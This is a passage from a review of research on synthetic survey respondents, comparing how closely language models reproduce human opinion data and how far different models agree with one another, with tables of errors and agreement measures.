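Small changes in setup seemed to affect the results a great deal. GPT-3.5 with a detailed profile, one question per prompt and a temperature of 1 gave a correlation of 0.24, the closest to the human figure. When only the temperature changed, the correlation was 0.17 at a temperature of 0, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

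Some of that variation is probably chance. Cummins ran each configuration only once, and a correlation based on 85 people has a standard error of about 0.1, so two runs with the same settings could easily differ by 0.2. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that this kind of noise can look like an effect of the prompt when a study takes only one sample per prompt. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) tested GPT, Gemini and Grok models at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. The overall distributions hardly changed with temperature, although individual answers changed more.

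But chance can't explain the full range. Among the 31 usable configurations at temperature zero, the correlations had a standard deviation of 0.37, more than three times the standard error.

The human benchmark is also weak. When Cummins split the 85 people in half at random, the correlations in the two halves differed by a median of 0.24. The synthetic samples differed from the human correlation by a median of 0.26, so they did almost as well as 42 or 43 real people. But the configuration that most often beat the human half-sample gave the model no personal information, so it was hardly simulating those people.

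Cummins found no set of choices that worked well on all three criteria. Configurations that ranked people better on belief in a just world also tended to reproduce that scale's distribution better, but they made larger errors in the correlation between the two scales. How well a configuration matched one scale's distribution was almost unrelated to how well it matched the other's.

In an exploratory analysis, the amount of personal information had a statistically significant effect on four of the five outcomes, the type of model on two, and how the questions were presented on one. The test statistics imply that personal information explained 37 percent of the variation in how well configurations ranked people on belief in a just world. The type of model explained no more than 12 percent of the variation in any outcome. But "type" only distinguishes reasoning models from others, so the analysis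 doesn't show how much the nine models differed.

### Re-running a well-known result

Cummins's second study applied the same approach to the interview task of Argyle and colleagues, in which a model predicts a respondent's missing answer from their other answers. He tested every combination of four models at different temperatures or reasoning levels, three prompt layouts and two amounts of information, for a total of 66 configurations. For each, he calculated how strongly every pair of answers was associated and correlated these strengths with those in the human data.

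The original GPT-3 sample scored 0.72. The new configurations scored from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The lowest score came from Llama 3.3 at temperature zero, with the original interview layout and reduced information. The highest came from GPT-3.5 at temperature 1.5, with all the available information and the respondent's traits written as a narrative.

The best score, 0.84, is less impressive than it looks. It must have come from a configuration with fewer than 100 complete respondents out of 500, because the highest score among configurations with at least 100 was 0.78. That configuration also missed the strength of the human associations by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.05 for the original sample. Some models refused to guess a person's race, gender or age, and others returned unusable text, so only 53 of the 66 configurations could be scored on every question. Without the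 questions on race, gender and age, all 66 could be scored, and the range widened to 0.01 to 0.86.

Choosing the best configuration on half of the human data and then using it on the other half worked only in the larger study. There, the configuration Cummins picked using half of the 500 respondents scored 0.88 on that half and 0.80 on the other. In the smaller study, the one he picked using half of the 85 people missed the human correlation by only 0.003 on that half but by 0.38 on the other. Success on one task also didn't carry over to another. GPT-3.5 at temperature 1.5 with full information did best in the second study, but in the first it was in the bottom third at recovering the correlation between the scales.

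### Changing the prompt and the model together

Chen and colleagues asked four models the same questions in two formats. In one format, the model gave a single answer for each persona, and in the other it gave a probability for every option. The table shows the results for the US survey. Divergence is the distance from the human distribution on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy is the share of individual answers that the model predicted correctly.

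| Model | Divergence, single answer | Divergence, probabilities | Accuracy, single answer | Accuracy, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 59% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 56% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.056 | 0.023 | 50% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.072 | 0.016 | 57% | 58% |

How closely the models matched the overall distribution depended mostly on the format, which accounts for about 90 percent of the variation among the eight divergences, while the model accounts for about 2 percent. For accuracy, the model accounts for more than 90 percent of the variation, mostly because the 8B Llama did worse than the others, and the format accounts for about 3 percent.

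These figures measure agreement with people, but they also limit how far the models can disagree with each other. When Haiku, Sonnet and the 70B Llama gave probabilities, all three were so close to the human distribution that no two of them could have differed by more than about 0.07 on average. With single answers, the limit is about 0.34. Changing the format can therefore change how far models appear to differ, as well as how accurate they are.

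Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė varied the persona across far more models. They scored each synthetic sample from 0 to 1 on how well it reproduced the human data, including the distributions of answers and the relationships between questions. Going from no persona to a full profile raised the score by 0.18 on average. This mattered about as much as the choice between a weak model and a strong one, since the middle 90 percent of models scored between 0.61 and 0.80 with full profiles.

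Adding detail to the persona did not raise every model's score, and it did not raise the average score at every step. The full profile raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 0.61 and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.02. The average score was 0.67 for personas with only age and gender, fell to 0.61 when role and education were added, and rose to 0.70 with the full profile.

Translating the questionnaire from Lithuanian into English changed the average answer to a question by 0.26 points, compared with 0.05 points between repeats in the same language. Writing the profile as a paragraph instead of a list typically changed a model's overall score by only 0.05, but it reordered the models considerably, with a correlation of 0.51 between the two rankings. The paragraph also left out two details about changes at the person's workplace, so the layout may not explain all of the reordering. A researcher who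 chose the top-scoring model with one layout could easily have chosen a different model with the other.

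## Human surveys repeated on several models

Several research teams have given multiple models a survey that people had already answered. Nearly all of these studies measure how far each model's answers are from people's, but few measure how much the models differ from one another. Their results still provide some information about agreement, because two models with errors of different sizes on the same question must have answered it differently.

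### Thirty policy questions

*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) used 30 questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey of more than 17,000 Americans. The questions asked whether people supported or opposed policies on abortion, guns, immigration, health care, the environment and trade. Each model received a respondent's traits, including party, and predicted that person's answers. The researchers then totaled the predictions for each policy. They chose 2021 because they were reasonably sure that every model's training data extended to that year.

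The paper is an unfinished draft. Its abstract gives the number of models as 18, but its tables have up to 31 entries, ranging from a 2.4B-parameter open-weight model to GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash.

Most of the models seem about equally good at predicting individual answers. Twenty of the 30 entries in the table of individual predictions were right 69 to 72 percent of the time, and the worst was right 60.5 percent. The study's figures imply that always guessing the majority opinion would have been right 57 percent of the time.

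Models can be equally accurate and still give different answers. GPT-5 mini, Microsoft's Phi-3 14B and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 13B were each right 70.5 percent of the time. Any two of them could agree on as few as 41 percent of answers, if they were never wrong about the same one, or on all of them, if they were wrong about exactly the same ones. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 58 percent.

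The models also rated their own confidence, and these ratings differed greatly between two models with similar accuracy. GPT-4.1 nano was right 70.1 percent of the time and reported high confidence in 43 percent of its answers, while GPT-5 mini was right 70.5 percent of the time and reported high confidence in 89 percent. Among the high-confidence answers, accuracy rose to 81 percent for GPT-4.1 nano but only to 72 percent for GPT-5 mini. Discarding the less confident answers would therefore leave very different samples from the two models.

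### Equal errors on different questions

The models differ more in their totals than in their individual accuracy. Their median errors over the 30 policies, measured as the gap between predicted and actual support, ranged from 6.5 to 22.8 percentage points. The table shows eight of the models, with errors in percentage points. The fourth column appears to record how often a model correctly predicted which side had the majority.

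| Model | Median error | Largest error | Correct majority, of 30 | Median error, Democrats | Median error, independents | Median error, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 6.5 | 48.3 | 22 | 9.6 | 10.5 | 27.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5 | 38.3 | 24 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 26.7 | 26 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 7.1 | 70.3 | 25 | 13.1 | 14.2 | 28.8 |
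| Gemma 3 4B | 9.7 | 62.8 | 22 | 9.4 | 11.1 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 61.2 | 27 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7 | 38.9 | 23 | 11.8 | 21.2 | 23.9 |
| Granite 4 Tiny | 22.8 | 57.5 | 20 | 20.8 | 19.2 | 25.2 |

Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Small have almost the same median error, but their estimates of public support for one policy must have differed by at least 43.6 points. Mistral Small was wrong by 70.3 points on that policy, while Gemini 3 Flash was never wrong by more than 26.7 points on any policy.

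GPT-5 mini and Gemma 3 4B have the same median error, nearly the same largest error, and almost the same error when the party figures are averaged by group size (16.0 and 15.9 points). But GPT-5 mini correctly identified the majority position on five more policies, so on at least five policies one model would report majority support and the other majority opposition. Their median errors for Republicans differ by 12.3 points, which is possible only if their estimates for Republicans differ by at least that much on at least one policy.

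Models from the same company can differ just as much. Gemini 2.0 Flash was never wrong by more than 30.4 points, but Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was wrong by 70.1 points on one policy, so the two differed by at least 39.7 points on that policy.

Noise is unlikely to explain gaps of this size. The tables list "claude" and "claude-3-haiku" as separate entries, but their figures are so similar that they look like two runs of one model. Their median errors were 8.7 and 8.4 points, and their errors for each party differed by no more than 0.2 points. Changing the order of the information in the prompt has a larger effect. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the traits of 200 respondents in 100 random orders, without changing the wording. The lowest and highest estimates of support for a policy were 6 to 20 points apart, depending on the policy. A researcher can therefore conclude little from a difference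 of a few points between two models, but the effect of reordering is still well short of 40 points.

### Approval ratings from five OpenAI models

In 2025, Verasight and the data journalist G. Elliott Morris tested five OpenAI models against 1,500 of Verasight's own respondents. Verasight sells surveys of human panels, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The questions included approval of President Trump and the "generic ballot", which asks which party's candidate a person would vote for in a congressional election.

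In the results quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), the models missed the human totals by 4 to 23 percentage points. That range covers two questions, so some of it may reflect the difference between questions. If the smallest and largest errors came from the same question, two models from the same company were at least 19 points apart on it. The models were alike in almost never answering "don't know", an answer about 3 percent of people gave.

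Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* describes the gains from GPT-5, the newest of the models, as negligible in that first test. To try to improve the results, Verasight then asked GPT-5 to reason step by step and gave it official records of whether the person had voted before and a real answer to a related question. GPT-5 still did not consistently reproduce the human results, and the additional information sometimes made it less accurate.

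Verasight has an incentive to find that synthetic respondents perform badly, but its figures are broadly similar to those from academic researchers. It reports errors of 4 to 23 points, close to the range of 6.5 to 22.8 that Shor and colleagues found for median errors, although the two measures are not strictly comparable.

### Errors in the same direction

Two models can be wrong in the same direction without agreeing. Suppose 50 percent of people support a policy, and two models estimate support at 60 and 85 percent. Both estimates are too high, and they differ by 25 points. Estimates of 40 and 65 percent also differ by 25 points, but one is too low and the other too high. The first pair averages 72.5 percent, far from the true figure, while the second averages 52.5 percent. A researcher who measures only the distance between models can't tell these cases apart.

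The policy study shows a weaker kind of shared error, in which models tend to be wrong about the same groups. All 31 entries had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats, and Republicans were the worst-estimated of the three groups in every entry except GPT-5 mini. In Pew Research Center's September 2026 experiment, Smith and colleagues likewise found that errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults. This could be partly because Republicans were more divided on the questions asked. If models assume that nearly everyone in a party follows the party line, they will make larger errors for the more divided party.

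Shor and colleagues placed each human and synthetic respondent on a single political scale, based on their whole pattern of answers. Their table of deviations includes a column for polarisation, which appears to compare the gap between Democrats and Republicans in the synthetic sample with the gap among people. Of the 27 models, 26 exaggerated the gap, by 22 to 324 percent.

Gemma 2 27B exaggerated it most, although it tied for the lowest error on totals. Llama 3.1 8B exaggerated it by only 59 percent and came closest to the human positions, but 24 of the 31 entries had lower errors on totals. This can happen because errors for opposing parties can cancel out in the totals. About 44 percent of the survey's respondents were Democrats, 29 percent independents and 27 percent Republicans. The figures below use those shares, but the percentages in support are invented.

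| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 55 | 30 | 59 |
| Polarised model | 98 | 55 | 2 | 59 |
| Muted model | 66 | 65 | 42 | 59 |

Both models match the public's total to the nearest whole number, but their estimates differ from each other by 32 points for Democrats and 40 points for Republicans.

Some errors seem to be shared by a group of models rather than by all of them. Five models from four developers (Google, Mistral, the Allen Institute and LG) had a largest error of between 69.7 and 70.4 points. The table doesn't identify the policy, but it was most likely the same one each time. If about 70 percent of people were on one side and these models put almost everyone on the other, each model's error would be about 70 points, the largest possible. Comparing any two of these models would then have shown near-perfect agreement on that policy.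 Gemini 3 Flash, whose estimates were never off by more than 26.7 points, would have given a very different estimate.

### Differences between social groups

Other studies disagree about whether models make social groups look too different or too similar. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that Pew's synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. By contrast, *Necessary for What?* (2026) reports that models kept the differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in their attitudes, most of all between religious and ethnic groups.

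Part of the explanation may be that models rely so heavily on party. Shor and colleagues found that party membership drove the models' predictions on every issue, with much less evidence that the models used other traits accurately. A model that bases each answer almost entirely on party will put Democrats and Republicans too far apart, and it will predict the same answer for a Catholic Republican and a Protestant Republican even where real Catholics and Protestants differ. None of these studies tested that explanation directly.

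Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, used ten surveys from the United States and Canada to compare the answers of three leading models with those of groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models understated the differences between groups on some topics and overstated them on others, and they rarely identified the groups that differed most. They were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

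Using the survey's average answer for every group, which assumes that groups do not differ, was more accurate than using the models' answers for each group.

Ratto also provides the most direct evidence that models disagree about groups. The three models distorted groups in different ways, sometimes even for the same group on the same question. Their shared weakness on disadvantaged groups therefore doesn't mean that they gave the same answers for those groups. If two companies used different models to find out what unemployed people think of a service, their figures could be wrong in different ways.

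### Five chatbots and 420 software developers

*Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony?* (Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos, 2026) makes the strongest claim that models resemble each other. Two of the researchers had earlier surveyed 420 software developers and designers in Silicon Valley, using 25 closed questions about ethics, politics and their workplaces. Many of the questions were new, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in their training data. In November 2025 the team gave the questionnaire to versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and a model called Incredible, and in January 2026 they added a newer Claude tool.

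The researchers uploaded the questionnaire to each chatbot and asked it to write 420 completed surveys for a typical mix of Silicon Valley technology workers. Most of the models could produce only 30 to 50 respondents at a time, so the team asked for more batches and told the models to vary the answers across the full 420. Unlike in the usual form of silicon sampling, the researchers built no personas. The procedure is closer to a verbalised distribution than to 420 separate interviews, because one reply contains dozens of invented people and the model controls the mix.

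The synthetic data were close to the human survey on demographics and party politics. They were far off on several findings that had surprised the researchers, and the models erred in the same direction. Among the real developers, 74 percent said they would build a feature that restricted people's freedom if their company pressed them to, compared with roughly 30 percent in each model's synthetic data. With 420 respondents, the margin of error on the human figure is only about 4 points. The human survey also found that political centrists were the least concerned about technology's effects. None of the models reproduced this, and they tended to present moderates as the sensible middle.

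Miklian and colleagues conclude that the models echo a shared conventional wisdom, and warn that agreement between them can create an illusion of confirmation. Their results support the claim that the models err in the same direction on these questions, but are weaker evidence that the models gave nearly identical answers. The paper reports no divergence or correlation for any pair of models, and it contradicts itself twice. According to one passage, no model had more than 50 percent of respondents agreeing that a chief executive's views shape the company's products, but according to another, all the models reproduced the finding that at least 75 percent believed this. The paper also reports that roughly 30 percent of each model's developers would build the harmful feature, yet its discussion describes the answers on ethics and moral choices as varying "dramatically" between models.

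The prompt may also have produced some of the similarity. Before starting, ChatGPT asked whether the answers should be random or reflect likely patterns, and the researchers replied "likely patterns" because they wanted to see each model's default picture of a Silicon Valley developer. That instruction encourages conventional answers, even from models that could have produced others.

The researchers also concentrated on results that had surprised them, and they acknowledge that before the survey they too had expected most developers to refuse unethical orders. A model whose answers follow the common expectation will be wrong on any question chosen because that expectation was wrong. On other questions, the same models might have looked more accurate while giving answers just as similar to one another.

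Miklian and colleagues also dropped DeepSeek from the later analysis. It could produce only 200 respondents in one conversation, and its answers to the more complex questions tended to repeat each other word for word. They attribute this to a lack of computing power for the task. The remaining models were therefore partly selected for their ability to give varied answers. Several statements in the paper still refer to all five models.

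### Answers that fit together too well

The Lithuanian study by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gives better evidence of a shared error, because its 37 models answered as separate employees and the researchers used the same measures for all of them. The human data came from 263 people surveyed in spring 2020 about their attitudes to change, engagement at work and performance.

A synthetic employee's answers to the 68 questions varied less than a real person's, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points compared with 1.19. The synthetic data also showed relationships between attitudes that were absent from the human data. Some analyses tested whether one attitude affects performance indirectly by changing another attitude. In seven of these analyses, the human data showed no significant effect, but the synthetic data showed a significant effect in four of those seven.

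These errors would matter to anyone using synthetic answers to study real employees. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used synthetic data to build a statistical model that predicted one measure from others. When they tested it on real people, it did worse than guessing the average. Its R², the share of variation it explained, was −0.14, compared with 0.28 for human data.

A simple program could also tell every model's synthetic sample from the human one. Its median score was 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So all 37 models differed from people, but they didn't necessarily resemble each other, because the program could have relied on a different clue for each model.

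The 37 models differed on other measures. One test compared how the questions about work engagement grouped together in the synthetic data and in the human data. For 10 models, the match was no better than would be expected if the questions had been shuffled, while for the other 27 it was better. A study of only one model could therefore reach either conclusion, depending on the model chosen.

Similar overall scores are again weak evidence of agreement, because two methods that generated answers in completely different ways scored almost the same. The best language model scored 0.81 out of 1. A statistical method that uses no language model, and only reproduces the distributions and correlations in other respondents' answers, scored 0.82. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89.

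In a study by Chen and colleagues, the models tied attitudes toward gender roles far too closely to political views. The researchers report that the study's two main failures appeared in all four models, in both the Claude and Llama families, and on both surveys. Comparing the results with those of a second model from another company would therefore not have exposed these failures.

### Why some studies find more agreement than others

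The number of answer options directly affects how often models agree. When a question has only two options, two models that are both wrong about a person must have given the same wrong answer. With five options, they can give different wrong answers. Suppose two models are each right 70.5 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options. They will agree on 58 percent of answers with two options and 52 percent with five, although the models are no more alike in the first case. With 300 options, as in the airport study, two models that are often wrong will rarely give the same answer by chance.

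When several models err in the same direction on a yes-or-no question, their agreement can also look like stronger evidence than it is. Each estimate can err only by being too high or too low, so four models erring at random would all err in the same direction one time in eight. One such case is therefore weak evidence, and a study needs the same pattern on many questions. Those questions must also be reasonably independent, because models that are wrong on one question about abortion will probably be wrong on the next one too.

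Models tend to agree on familiar survey questions but may agree or disagree on new ones, because accuracy limits how far apart their estimates can be. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes a fourth study, for which the company tried to build the best system it could. The estimates were about 2 points from the human result on familiar political questions but up to 12.8 points off on new ones. Two models that are each within 2 points of the human result can't be more than 4 points apart. If each is 12.8 points off, their estimates could be identical or 25.6 points apart, depending on whether they err in the same direction.

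Verasight's attempts to improve the system also suggest that different sets of predictions shared some of their errors on new questions. The system did not improve with newer models, more synthetic respondents or ensembles, which combine several sets of predictions. Averaging four predictions with unrelated errors of similar size would cut the typical error roughly in half, but averaging does not reduce an error that all the predictions share.

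Errors in these studies were also larger for groups than for totals. In the same study, the error was 6.6 points for totals and 10 to 14 points for groups defined by party. For Verasight's first test, FlowingData reports an average error of about 8 points for the main demographic groups, and as much as 15 points for Black respondents' disapproval of Trump. Larger errors leave more room for models to disagree, and opposite errors that cancel out in a total do not cancel out when groups are reported separately. In the policy study, Gemini 3 Flash's typical error was 6.7 points for the whole public but 20 points for Democrats and 33 for Republicans. Two research teams, one using that model and the other a different one, could publish nearly the same national figure but give a political party quite different advice about its own voters.

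## Do more capable models agree more?

If better models learn the same patterns from overlapping text, they should disagree less with each generation. The airport study found no such trend among its Llama models, but it covered only a few older ones. Most of the evidence for convergence comes from studies of what models choose or write when they are not assigned a persona. These studies measure capability in different ways, including test scores, size and release date.

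### Utilities fitted to forced choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that models' preferences converge. The researchers described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and showed them in pairs to 23 models, which had to choose the one they preferred by answering only A or B. They presented each pair in both orders and repeated the question to estimate the probability of each choice. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to select the most informative ones.

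To turn the choices into a ranking, they fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the value of each outcome as a normally distributed quantity with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x 84 percent of the time. The fitted means are the language model's utilities, one for each of the 500 outcomes.

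Mazeika and colleagues compared the utilities that pairs of models assigned to the same outcomes. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if one model's list of utilities is a positive multiple of the other's and around 0 if the lists are unrelated. Similarity rose substantially with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. In a second check, utilities varied less among models with similar scores when those scores were high. The researchers suggest that overlapping training text is the cause.

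Part of the increase could come from falling noise. In the same study, weaker models more often made circular choices, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices less well. Random error in either list lowers the similarity between them, even if the underlying preferences are the same. For correlations, the usual formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂),

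where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of variation in each list that are not noise. Suppose the true correlation between any two models is 0.8. Two noisy models with r = 0.5 will appear to correlate at 0.40, and two consistent ones with r = 0.95 at 0.76. Similarity would seem to rise with capability although no preferences had converged. Plain cosine similarity does not correct for this.

### Objections and a partial replication

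Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, object to the forced choices in Mazeika and colleagues' study, which reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries, using a four-point scale with no neutral answer and a five-point scale with one. The four-point scale again produced a ranking of countries, but on the five-point scale GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair.

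Supporters of forced choices can reply that the fitted utility model already allows for indifference. If a language model has no preference between two options, averaging over both orders gives each option 50 percent, and the fit assigns them equal utilities. But GPT-4o's forced choices still produced an uneven ranking after this kind of averaging, so they seem to reveal slight leanings that don't show up when GPT-4o can decline to choose.

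This matters for convergence because cosine similarity ignores how strong a model's preferences are overall. Two models could score close to 1 because they share slight leanings on questions that both would have answered with "no preference" if it had been offered. But the neutral option was tested on only one model and one topic, so the test does not show how much of the convergence across the 500 outcomes comes from such slight leanings.

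Wang and colleagues replicated part of the original result with 20 models that had to carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models, as measured by an index of test scores, had stronger preferences and made fewer circular choices. When models chose among questions to answer, the correlation between the index and the frequency of circular choices was −0.67, or −0.60 after excluding models that strongly favoured the first or second option. When they chose among work tasks, the correlation with the same exclusion was only −0.25, which was not statistically significant.

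The evidence on convergence was less clear. On the work tasks, weaker models tended to agree more with other weaker models, and stronger models with other stronger ones. If weak models were just noisier versions of strong ones, a weak model would correlate better with a strong model than with another weak one, so the two groups seem to prefer somewhat different work.

Agreement also depended on what the models were allowed to do. When Wang and colleagues let the models write about anything, a language model labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative". When they gave the models web search and a command line, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

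*AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) has since used forced choices to rank people, companies and countries by how much 2026 models favour them. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) describes these rankings as nearly identical across models. The dashboard covers only leading models, so it can't show that agreement has risen with capability.

### Choosing the important sentences

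The clearest increase in agreement over time comes from a reading task. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) used 120 web documents that people had highlighted on a platform run by one of the researchers. The readers had no instructions, and by default they could not see other people's highlights on the page. The researchers asked 18 models from 11 developers to rank every sentence in each document by importance, and kept the top fifth of each ranking. For comparison, they took readers who had highlighted at least that many sentences and randomly sampled that number from each reader's highlights.

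Two selections can overlap just because both favour, say, long sentences near the beginning. To correct for this, Nakayashiki and Watanabe repeatedly replaced the selected sentences with random ones of similar length and position, and calculated how much overlap to expect. Their measure is

excess agreement = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / number of sentences selected.

Each model or reader selected 14 sentences from a typical 70-sentence document. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 8.7 of these, compared with 5.9 expected from length and position, an excess of +0.203. Two readers shared 4.1, compared with 3.5 expected, an excess of +0.040. As a check on the correction, comparisons with randomly selected sentences gave an excess within 0.006 of zero.

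Across all 153 pairs of models, the median agreement was +0.093, so the GPT and Claude pair was unusually similar. Agreement rose with size, from +0.041 between two small models to +0.164 between two frontier models. It also rose with release date.

| Excess agreement | 2024 models | 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| With another model from the same year | +0.056 | +0.178 |
| With a human reader | +0.013 | +0.037 |

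Both kinds of agreement roughly tripled, but agreement with readers levelled off at about +0.040, the score two readers reach with each other. A model could score higher than this by choosing the sentences that are most popular among readers in general. The consensus of six readers would score an estimated +0.056 against another reader, though this estimate is based on only 15 documents. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached +0.047, which was not clearly above the score for two readers.

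Four OpenAI models added after the main analysis fit the same pattern. Their agreement scores with readers ranged from +0.029 to +0.042, while their median score with the earlier frontier models was +0.224.

The cause of the increase is harder to establish because the 2024 and 2026 groups differed in model size and openness as well as date. The 2024 group had one closed model and four open ones, none of them frontier models. The 2026 group had five closed models and one open one, and three of the six were frontier models. Among OpenAI models of similar standing released over a few months, neither kind of agreement rose steadily with release date.

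Newer models may also agree more with each other because each is more consistent with itself. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe repeated the same prompt, self-agreement was only +0.101 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and +0.272 for GPT-5.4. If these two models represent their generations, agreement between different models was 55 percent of self-agreement in 2024 and 65 percent in 2026. By this rough calculation, most of the threefold increase in agreement between models reflects rankings that are more repeatable. This matters to researchers who average many replies from each model, because averaging removes noise but not differences in what the models consider important.

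The comparison with people also favours the models, because it used each model's highest-ranked sentences but a random selection of each reader's highlights. When the researchers selected the models' sentences the same way as the readers', agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell from +0.203 to +0.122, still about three times the figure for readers.

The models also shared an instruction, while the readers had none. Researchers had a model select sentences twice, once by ranking them by importance and once by predicting readers' highlights. These two selections agreed 39 percent as much as two selections made under the same instruction. Agreement between models can therefore depend heavily on giving them the same task.

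### One-word answers from 105 models

Parikh asked models for single-word answers to avoid having to judge similarity. He gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and counted exact matches. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the answers to the tree prompt. When he asked the models to pick a word, 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity".

People's answers varied more than the models'. In 20 categories with published data from US students, the most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers on average, compared with 36 percent of the students'. When Parikh counted one vote per model, models and people had the same most common answer in only five of the 14 categories with full human data.

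He scored each model by how unusual its answers were compared with the other models' answers. The score for each answer is −log₂ of its share of the other models' answers, so an answer that makes up half of them scores 1 bit and one that makes up a quarter scores 2. The models' average scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

Across six major developers, newer models tended to give more typical answers, with a correlation of −0.27 between release order and how atypical a model's answers were. But this comparison mixed small models with flagships. When Parikh compared models only within each of those groups, the correlation weakened to −0.12 and was no longer statistically significant. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more typical over time, while several of Claude's fifth-generation models were less typical than their predecessors.

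Random sampling accounted for part of the apparent individuality of some models. The older WizardLM-2 had one of the highest scores at temperature 1 (3.04) but the lowest of all the models at temperature 0 (0.94). Its most likely answers were very ordinary, but at temperature 1 it often gave less likely ones.

Models also agreed more when they reasoned before answering. Of 25 models with optional reasoning, 22 gave more typical answers with it on, and their average score was 1.54 bits with reasoning and 2.10 without. In a comparison between an older model without reasoning and a newer one with it, the effect of this setting could therefore look like an effect of release date.

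### The dispute over open-ended text

One-word answers leave little room for variety, so other researchers have studied longer replies. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations and collected 50 replies to each request from each model. They used an embedding model to measure how similar the replies were in meaning. The average similarity between two models was 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for replies to unrelated requests. In one case, two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

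Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that replies to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two replies to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They therefore compared replies to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one that called time a river and another that called it a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent exceeded 0.8, the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues took from the original study as its sign of convergence.

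The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a smaller effect remains. However, the figure they used from that study, 61.2 percent of pairs above 0.8, describes repeated replies from the same model, so it is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that they agree with one another. The averages between different models range from 0.71 to 0.82, and even replies with different ideas reach about 0.71.

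Examining the ideas themselves gives clearer evidence of agreement. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time and had a language model label what each of the 750 replies compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the replies. But people also commonly describe time as a river, and neither study has a human baseline to show whether models do so more often. The team tried to collect human answers through crowdsourcing but discarded the responses because it suspected that most came from language models.

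*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared model replies with human answers. It used 390 prompts in 13 languages, with about three volunteer-written answers per prompt and 50 replies per prompt from each of 23 open-weight models. Average similarity was 0.857 between replies from the same model, 0.750 between replies from different models and 0.657 between people's answers. Replies from different models were more alike than people's answers in every language except Basque.

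The models' replies were about four times as long as the human ones, which might affect their similarity. Davey and colleagues shortened the replies and found that length did not explain why each model repeated itself, but they did not run this check on the comparison between models.

They also tested whether the effect was stronger in languages a model handled well, as measured by translation quality. It was, but they measured similarity between replies from the same model, so the result links capability to repetition and offers little evidence about agreement between models. Some very small models appeared to give diverse answers in Japanese and Basque only because their text was incoherent, which is another case where incompetence can be mistaken for disagreement.

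Studies of successive releases have had mixed results. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) measured the distance between replies from different model families over three years of releases. The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 when models were asked to invent unusual uses for objects, but only from 0.34 to just above 0.32 on open-ended requests from Jiang and colleagues' collection.

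By contrast, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) highlights three measures on which models became more like themselves but less like one another between 2024 and 2026. It also reports that models share much of their content but begin and end their replies in distinctive ways. A comparison of whole replies can therefore show convergence or divergence depending on how it weights content and style, while a survey tally records only content.

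### Correlated errors

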